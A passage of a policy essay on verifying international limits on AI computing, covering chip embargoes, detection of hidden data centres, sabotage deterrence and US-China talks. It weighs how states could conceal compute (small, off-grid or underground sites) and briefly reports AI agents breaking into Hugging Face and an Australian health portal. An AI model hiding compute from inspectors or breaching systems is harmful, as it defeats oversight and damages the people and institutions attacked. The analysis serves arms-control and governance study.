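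How quickly a refusing state's existing chips lose value depends on what the state wants from them. If other countries double their computing capacity every year and the state gets no new chips, its capacity relative to theirs will fall to an eighth of its starting level after three years. But if the state keeps up with the research, its old chips could by then do what would take 27 times as many today, based on the estimate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite.

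A state under embargo would fall behind its rivals in AI, but the systems it could build would still get closer to any given level of danger. The embargo would hurt a government that wants the best AI in the world, but would do much less to stop one that needs only a single dangerous system.

In arms control, "breakout time" is the time between an open break with an agreement and a dangerous result. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that breakout could be quick under their draft because it leaves chips in place. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, breakout might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive design so that people could keep using existing AI.

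Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that a company needs about half a year to buy up to $1 billion worth of chips, and one to two years to build a $3 billion data centre. On those figures, a state that lost a site's chips and buildings would need at least a year to replace them. If the site is intact but switched off, the state could be training again within hours of defeating the locks. Removing chips therefore gains outsiders far more time than suspending their use, but a state that refuses inspection will not let them remove anything. They would have to move the chips out before a dispute, for instance to the third-country sites in Plan A.

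### Finding undeclared sites

An inspectorate cannot suspend a site it does not know about, but an agreement could let it shut down a state's declared chips if the state refused to let inspectors search a suspected secret site. The state would then lose more by refusing, though this works only if someone already suspects the site.

Sales records are a good place to start looking for hidden chips. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners, and about 3.4 million to small companies and unknown buyers elsewhere. Further work would probably trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That is about 5 per cent of the total, more than three times the share that Plan A's designers expect to miss. Governments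 might miss fewer, because they could demand records that Epoch AI cannot.

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that Epoch AI's map of data centres covered an estimated 15 per cent of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered by November 2025. The project had looked only for the largest sites, so the rest was not necessarily secret.

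Satellites can help find data centres. Epoch AI identifies them by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, and uses older images to see when construction began. In a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, software examining satellite images recognised every data centre in the sample that used more than 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. *How to Catch a GPU* bases its estimate of what satellites can reliably find on this single study, and acknowledges that intelligence agencies may do better.

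The table shows why small sites are harder to find and how long each site would need to train a model. It assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, the same speed as in the earlier example of a seized site.

| Number of H100s | What outsiders might notice | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A power demand of about 130 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |
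| 10,000 | A large cooling plant beside a small building | 3 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or supermarket's | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | Little; the chips fit in a 12-metre container | 290 days | 79 years |

*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that outsiders could find most sites with 10,000 H100s if nobody tried to hide them. If a state did try, outsiders could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though 100,000 would be difficult to hide. The draft treaty's limit would therefore be hard to enforce, because a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would reach it in three days. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would be easier to enforce, because the same site would have to run undetected for most of a year to reach it.

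Electricity records offer another clue, because data centres draw a steady load day and night while most offices do not. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for analysts to examine each one. But other industries also use power steadily, including cryptocurrency mining. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A government could also keep a site out of the grid's records by powering it from its own generators.

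Import and payment records can also help reveal hidden facilities. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests comparing a region's chip imports with the needs of its declared sites, and having banks report unusual purchases. It cites a case from the early 2010s in which a bank's report of suspicious activity exposed an international bribery scheme, and investigators seized more than $100 million. These methods work less well against a state that makes its own chips or controls its own banks.

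Informants can reveal a site of any size. Wasil and colleagues point to an American programme that pays people who expose securities fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. In 2018 it awarded $83 million to three people who had reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. An employee of a secret military laboratory would face much greater dangers, and the state might block contact with outsiders. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews, so that employees would not have to initiate contact. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other country's help.

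Teague and colleagues consider a hidden data center more likely to be underground or disguised on land than on the seabed. They found that powering and cooling 100,000 H100s on the seabed would be feasible, but that repairs would be a severe problem. Laying the power cables would also require specialized ships that outsiders can track, and perhaps 20 to 30 of these exist in the world. They also found that satellites are most useful while an underwater site is being built or repaired, since in most waters its heat would be hard to detect once it was running.

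Construction also gives outsiders more time to find a secret site on land. Suppose they have a 50 per cent chance of discovering a secret 10,000-chip site in any year. If the site is already built when the agreement begins, their chance of finding it before it reaches 10²⁴ FLOP is about half a per cent, and before it reaches 10²⁶ FLOP about 42 per cent. If the state must first spend a year building it, those chances rise to about 50 and 71 per cent. Only the 71 per cent chance exceeds the 67 per cent needed for deterrence in the earlier example.

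An agreement is most vulnerable to sites that already exist when it begins. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden capacity only when a state joins. An amnesty at that stage could help by letting a government declare a secret site and keep using it under inspection. The government would then lose less by declaring the site than by having inspectors find it later.

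### Leaving the agreement

A state that can make enough of its own chips can leave openly and ignore an embargo. China cannot yet match American supplies. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with about 6.9 million for the United States. Nvidia's best chips are also five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's.

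These figures suggest that China would be far behind in a race for the largest models, but it could still exceed a fixed limit on training compute. Even if B300s were no faster than H100s, 62,000 of them could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 hours and 10²⁶ FLOP in 47 days. An embargo on China could therefore preserve an American lead without keeping Chinese developers below a level that both governments considered dangerous.

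A new producer would struggle to keep its factories secret. *How to Catch a GPU* describes covert production of frontier chips as infeasible today because the plants are large and complex, and predicts that any future secret plant would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to an existing plant takes about two years. Other governments would therefore have some warning that a state was preparing to leave, but they would need to agree on a response before the new chips arrived.

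Better algorithms make hidden facilities harder to find because the same task needs fewer chips. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third each year, a task that takes 10,000 chips today will take 1,000 in just over two years and 100 in a little over four. A site that satellites can find now would shrink to one that looks like any other commercial building, and then to the size of a shipping container. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limits and would have many more places to search.

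Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery during an agreement could make its limits obsolete with little warning. Their reasons for restricting research as well as chips include such jumps, steady progress, and the chance that a different approach to AI would need far less computing.

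Readers of the AI Futures Project's Plan A disagreed about whether limits on computing would be enough. One commenter expected researchers to find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted to stop them from sharing their findings. Another replied that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing, so limiting chips would slow the research too. Neither gave conclusive evidence. If the second commenter is right, limits on computing would remain effective for much longer.

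Secrecy would not solve the problem between the two leading governments. If American and Chinese officials monitored each other's laboratories, as the first commenter proposed, both governments would learn of an efficient new method and could use it in secret. The agreement would then hold only if each government were too afraid of the resulting AI to build it.

### Sanctions and threats of force

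Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, governments would start with diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions, and could move on to disrupting a dangerous project. Economic sanctions are reversible and carry little risk of war. But they act slowly, and rulers can shift much of the hardship onto their people, as Iraq's and Iran's did. They also work poorly against a country that others need as a market or supplier.

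The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American security think tank, claims that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent others from enforcing them. It concludes that agreements with China tend to disadvantage the United States. But any large economy can resist enforcement this way, and the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement while Iran was observing its limits. The same objection applies to sanctions against either of the draft's two leading members.

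Withholding chips is more precise than a general trade embargo because it targets the activity that caused the concern. It loses its effect if the state has stockpiled chips or can make its own. The supplier also loses sales and gives its customer a reason to develop a domestic chip industry.

Some strategists would rely on sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, describes a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. The expectation of sabotage is supposed to deter the attempt.

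This proposal has an advantage over conditional use because it does not need the target's consent or a lock inside its chips. It might also make inspection more attractive, since a government could admit inspectors to show that it had nothing worth attacking. But Teague and colleagues note that deterrence by sabotage depends on locating a rival's computing, so a hidden site would defeat both deterrence and inspection.

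Rivals would also have to recognise an aggressive bid, which is harder than recognising a nuclear test because AI research advances gradually and much of it has ordinary commercial uses. If the threshold is vague, a government may cross it without realising, or its rival may attack too early. Covert sabotage can also delay a project without deterring anyone, because the victim may mistake it for an ordinary fault.

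A threat of force counts only to the extent that the target believes it. In the earlier model, suppose that an attack would cost the violator 80, but the violator sees only a one-in-ten chance that anyone would carry it out. The expected loss is then

0.1 × 80 = 8

A nuclear power might reasonably consider an attack much less likely, because the attacker would risk retaliation. If it puts the chance at one in a hundred, its expected loss is less than 1, so the threat of attack deters it less than a modest suspension that it considers certain.

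An attack may also leave outsiders knowing less. After the 2025 strikes on Iran, inspectors lost most of their access and could no longer account for Iran's enriched uranium. A country whose data centres had been bombed would still have its researchers, and it would have good reason to hide the replacements. Force might delay a large, visible project by a year or more, but it is unlikely to restore inspection.

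### Popper's premises applied to AI chips

Popper's scheme works only if the state needs the input that others control. States do need AI chips today, at least for large models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI, and notes that American companies develop the best ones. Anthropic was arguing for keeping those chips from China, but Sastry and colleagues also single out computing, as the easiest ingredient to govern. States will depend less on chips as algorithms become more efficient.

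The state must also be unable to replace the input or store enough of it. Most countries cannot replace imported AI chips, and China can do so only in part. Chips differ from the coal in Popper's example mainly in how long a delivery lasts. A furnace needs more coal every week, so whoever controls the coal has continuing power over the furnace, whereas a chip keeps working for years after delivery. An operating licence that expires would give whoever renews it similar power over the chips.

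The condition can be enforced only if misuse of the chips arouses suspicion. A new site with 100,000 chips probably would, but one with 1,000 might not. At a declared site, the same machines can produce both permitted and forbidden models, and the tools for telling them apart are still mostly prototypes.

Popper's argument also depends on the other powers acting before the state can turn the seized resources into military strength. With coal and steel they would probably have had months, but a state could finish a forbidden training run at a large seized site before most governments had met to discuss the seizure. Turning the model into military power might take much longer, and nobody knows how long. But once the state has copied the model, other countries cannot undo the breach by retaking the site.

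The condition can be enforced only if the other powers have superior force and the will to use it. The United States and China together have enough force against almost any third country, but not against each other, because either could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Their willingness to use force is also uncertain. The seizure of a data centre would be highly visible, but governments might disagree about whether a training run was worth a war.

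The controllers must be fair, but those who control AI chips have a conflict of interest. The United States government sets the conditions for buying the chips, and American companies compete with many of the buyers. China would have the same conflict if it held a key to American chips. Popper's courts of appeal might restrain an international inspectorate, but neither government has agreed to let a court overrule its decisions about chips.

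Finally, Popper assumed that the state had lost a war, so the victors did not need its consent. If a country imports its chips, sellers can gain some of the leverage that victors have by attaching conditions to the sale, as uranium exporters did with India. Neither the United States nor China has been defeated, and neither depends on the other for all its computing, so each would have to agree to the terms.

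## Would the states and companies that hold the chips accept such an arrangement?

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into its AI data centres. Any serious agreement needs both of them, because they have about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity. So far they have agreed to keep talking, to warn each other about serious AI incidents and, according to the United States, to keep humans involved in military decisions.

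### Whose consent an agreement needs

According to Epoch AI, the United States hosted about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China 15 per cent. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's summary that draws partly on Epoch AI, puts the European Union below 5 per cent and all other countries together at 5 per cent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at about 11 per cent, but it measures electrical power rather than computing performance. The forecast assumes that by 2031 China will have 15 per cent, Europe 5 and other countries 11, which would leave the United States with 69.

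Even a small share of the world's AI chips can be dangerous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's total equals 17.1 million H100s. One per cent of that is 171,000. If those chips worked together at the speed assumed earlier for a seized site, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit on training runs, in about four hours. The United States and China could start the arrangement without a country that held this share, but they could not ignore it for long.

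Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI calculated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The US government could therefore bring most of the world's AI chips under inspection by regulating these five firms, although other governments would have to admit inspectors to the sites the firms run abroad.

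### The leader's reasons

The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI, not just the systems far beyond human ability that Scher and colleagues fear. In Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of SI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He later said he was open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd's (2026) *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. The White House's September accord with AI companies is voluntary, so it gives nobody the power to suspend a data centre.

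The simplest reason for the United States to refuse is that it is ahead and expects to gain a lot by winning. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead because they were the best defence against Chinese models, which he blamed for every AI-based attack. He was wrong about at least one attack, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on OpenAI's models. Staying ahead of China would not prevent that kind of accident.

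The United States, which is in the lead, also has reasons to accept. If American developers need to slow down because they cannot control their systems, they can do so more safely if China is slowing down too. The United States can also ask for better terms while it is ahead than it could after China had caught up. But these reasons will persuade an American government only if it believes it might lose control of AI or lose its lead, and Trump's public statements suggest he expects neither.

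Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). That policy would also block part of Plan A, under which the United States might build new data centres in a third country so that China could destroy them if the agreement broke down.

Domestic politics could change the American position. According to KJZZ, voters in both parties showed in the November midterm elections that they opposed unlimited growth in data centres, though their objections were mainly about noise and the environment. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but Congress could do both without admitting foreign inspectors.

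### The follower's reasons

Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This statement would make an inspection proposal harder to dismiss as a purely American concern, though it doesn't commit China to inspection.

Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A government that believes this has good reason to reject any agreement that would keep it in second place. But China would also gain from inspection, because it would learn what the United States was building, and the agreement would restrain the country most likely to build superintelligence first.

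The United States could offer China better chips in return for inspection access, as uranium exporters did with India. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, and that they were "probably many years behind". If the gap is that large, better chips would be a valuable offer. But Trump wants to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none.

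China also controls materials the United States needs. It had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers until the end of November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Each government could supply the other on condition that inspections continued, but at present both use these supplies as leverage in a trade dispute. The United States tightened its chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and China threatened countermeasures. A government that expects its supplies to depend on tariffs and elections will not accept inspections of its data centres in exchange for them.

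### What the talks have produced

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The two governments had held their first AI dialogue by 24 September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At the end of Xi's Washington visit, they published almost identical statements saying they would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither statement mentions inspection or verification.

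On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this promise. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. The two presidents were due to meet next in December, at the Miami summit of the G20 group of large economies.

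The incident channel is the most practical result. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that it might be used when an AI agent breaks into computers in the other country. Both governments would first need laws requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and then need to agree on which ones to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on incidents that do great physical or economic damage, such as an AI accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing the hospital to close.

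Such a channel would give each government a regular way to raise a suspicion, but the other would not have to stop anything or let inspectors in. It could still make conditional use easier to agree on later, since governments that have agreed on what counts as a serious incident have practised deciding which events call for a response. McGuire thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the two governments could agree to, and the November meeting gave little reason to change that judgment.

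### States with few chips

Countries with few chips face many of AI's dangers but have little control over its development. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In Britain, a cyberattack that officials believe used AI disrupted the work and pensions ministry in November. Inspection would be a small burden for these countries because they have few large sites to open to inspectors.

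Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its November 2027 summit. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that his principles include independent verification. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* says independent experts would assess how well companies manage risks. Such assessments would be much weaker than inspections of a rival state's data centres, so they may be easier to accept. Burnham was responding to a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though the institute said this was highly uncertain.

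The plan needs American and Chinese approval. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises reporting by Politico, says few people know what form the compact would take and that Burnham will probably begin with private talks. One person familiar with the plan said success would be a huge victory for middle powers. Middle powers can write standards and offer inspectors whom both rivals might accept, but they can't make either country admit the inspectors.

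The United Nations has a similar weakness. AI laboratories briefed its Security Council on 23 September, but either the United States or China could veto any resolution that followed.

Countries with few chips also have a reason to distrust an agreement between the United States and China, because it could leave them permanently dependent on American and Chinese AI. Plan A would address this by giving middle powers a share of computing capacity when they join. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading laboratory's computing capacity. Middle powers would have more reason to trust this promise if they received the capacity before giving up the right to build their own.

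### The companies' reasons

Some people inside the AI laboratories want governments to slow the laboratories down. Employees of AI companies asked governments in an open letter to "pace" the development of the most advanced models, and *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, responds to that letter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls for independent evaluators, audits and measures to manage the pace. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote the same month that researchers would have to leave the "default path" for people to stay in control.

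A laboratory that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but a rule that binds every laboratory prevents most of that loss. This makes a laboratory's support for regulation easier to believe, although a company near the front may also welcome rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Supporting evaluators under American law is also a much smaller step than supporting foreign inspectors, and China would have to take the American evaluators' findings on trust.

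The owners of the data centres have different interests. Suppose, as in the earlier example of false alarms, that renting an H100 costs 2 dollars an hour. Switching off every AI chip in the world would then cost

17.1 million chips × 24 hours × $2 = about $820 million a day

The five largest owners would bear about $580 million of that. Conditional use would cost them far less if inspectors could verify ordinary work, but the tools for verifying it are not ready, so many sites might have to close at first.

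An agreement that limited only the training of the most powerful models would threaten less of the chip owners' business than a broader one. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing capacity probably does not go to the leading laboratories, but expects their share to grow, perhaps greatly within a few years. Owners may therefore resist such limits more strongly later, when a larger part of their income depends on those laboratories.

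### Would it need a surveillance state?

Many critics of Plan A say that it would reduce people's freedom. Scott Alexander replies on Astral Codex Ten that American controls on medicines such as Xanax, which cover factories and pharmacies, have barely affected most people's freedom. He expects chip factories to be easier to regulate than drug factories because there are fewer of them and larger companies own them. He roughly estimates that the rules would move the chip industry from about the middle of American industries, ranked by how tightly they are regulated, to the top 5 per cent.

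Alexander distinguishes the direct burden of a rule from what governments do to enforce it. The American ban on cocaine, for example, led police to carry out raids without warning and search people in the street. He thinks chip controls would resemble the rules on Xanax more than the war on cocaine.

That comparison works while dangerous AI needs large groups of expensive chips. Drug enforcement became intrusive because cocaine is easy to hide and many people want it, and AI chips could come to resemble it in both respects. The draft treaty starts monitoring at sixteen H100s. If the computing needed for a given result keeps falling to a third each year, a fifth of one H100 will be able to do the same work in four years:

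16 ÷ 3⁴ = about 0.2

Inspectors would then have to monitor very small machines, unless governments stopped researchers from finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research, which would mean monitoring researchers as well as chips. To find undeclared sites, inspectors might also check bank payments and electricity use.

Alexander also points out that people already live with a good deal of surveillance. Banks report suspicious payments, and about a dozen OpenAI employees once debated whether to tell the police about a user who later killed eight people in Canada. That is a poor reason to add more. His stronger reply is that Plan A would reduce one kind of surveillance, because it calls for consumer AI services to keep no record of users' conversations.

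The surveillance objection is therefore weak against registering and inspecting large data centres for a decade, but strong against a halt of several decades whose limits keep falling. Supporters of the longer halt cannot promise that the monitoring will stay small, so they have to argue that the danger justifies it.

### Who would gain an advantage

How much of its lead the United States would keep under an agreement depends on what the agreement limits. If governments froze the number of chips in each country, the United States would keep about five times as much computing capacity as China. If they set one limit on the size of any training run, China could reach it too, and the American lead would matter much less. China is therefore likely to refuse a freeze on chips, and the United States is likely to refuse a common limit on training runs. A moving ceiling like Plan A's might divide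 the loss between them, because both countries could keep advancing, but the United States would still have to wait for China.

The order of the steps could also favour one side, as it did under the Baruch Plan of 1946. If China had to list its chips before the United States gave anything up, China would bear the early risk. The two governments could reduce this problem by declaring similar sites on the same day.

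Rules on where chips may be kept could favour large companies over small ones. The draft treaty might require owners to move small clusters into larger monitored sites. This would make inspection easier, but it would also bring business to the companies that already own most of the capacity. An agreement could limit this effect by letting universities and small firms share sites of their own.

### Who would hold the power

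An inspectorate that could stop every large data centre would have great power over the economy. Its officials might favour a government, protect established companies or suppress research for political reasons. Short time limits on emergency stops and an independent appeal panel would help, but only if the strongest governments obeyed rulings against them.

Alexander replies that power could become more concentrated without an agreement, because one company might win the AI race and take control of a large part of the economy, either alone or with its government. Plan A's rule that companies must publish their research is meant to prevent this, but he doubts that governments would adopt the whole package. They could ban new downloadable models, which would increase their control, but omit the publishing rule that would spread power more widely.

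This is a serious weakness, because the most dangerous parts of the plan would appeal most to governments. They could guard against it by linking the parts in law, so that the ban on new models would lapse if the publication rule were not in force.

### The cost of delay

Alexander expects chip rules to raise prices by perhaps a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30 per cent a year. A 4 per cent increase would undo only about six weeks of that decline. People would lose much more if a halt delayed a system that could cure diseases. The draft treaty makes exceptions for purposes such as medicine, but it would still deliberately delay the most capable systems, perhaps for decades.

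How harmful that delay would be depends on what the systems would do. Someone who thinks they would probably be safe will believe that each year of waiting loses lives the systems could have saved, while someone who expects them to end in catastrophe will believe that waiting gives up nothing. Governments have not agreed on which outcome is more likely, which is a strong reason to look for steps that would be useful in either case.

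### Preparing without committing to a halt

Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, propose steps of this kind. They are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate badly. But they argue that governments must prepare now if they are to be able to slow it carefully later. They accept only measures that would be cheap or useful even if the feared risks never appeared, would not disadvantage cautious laboratories and countries, and would not create a regulator that others could easily misuse.

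They list faster development of verification technology among seven areas for action because it would let governments that distrust each other make agreements. They also recommend that Congress require companies to report serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would give developers 72 hours to do so. Such reporting would supply the American half of what Triolo says the incident channel needs.

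Preparation has risks too. Another of their seven areas is extending the American lead over China, to gain time and bargaining power. China may see this as evidence that the United States wants an advantage more than an agreement. Some tools could do harm if no agreement followed. For example, a government could use a working off switch in a trade dispute. A device that only checks a declared computation is harder to use against its owner, so research on checking workloads is a safer place to start than research on stopping them.

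Alexander does not expect governments to adopt Plan A soon either, and would begin with reversible steps. But reliable checks may come too late if work on them waits for political support. Harack and colleagues think they would need five years of work. Work begun in January 2027 would finish around the start of 2032, two years after superintelligence would arrive in Plan A's scenario if nobody delayed it.
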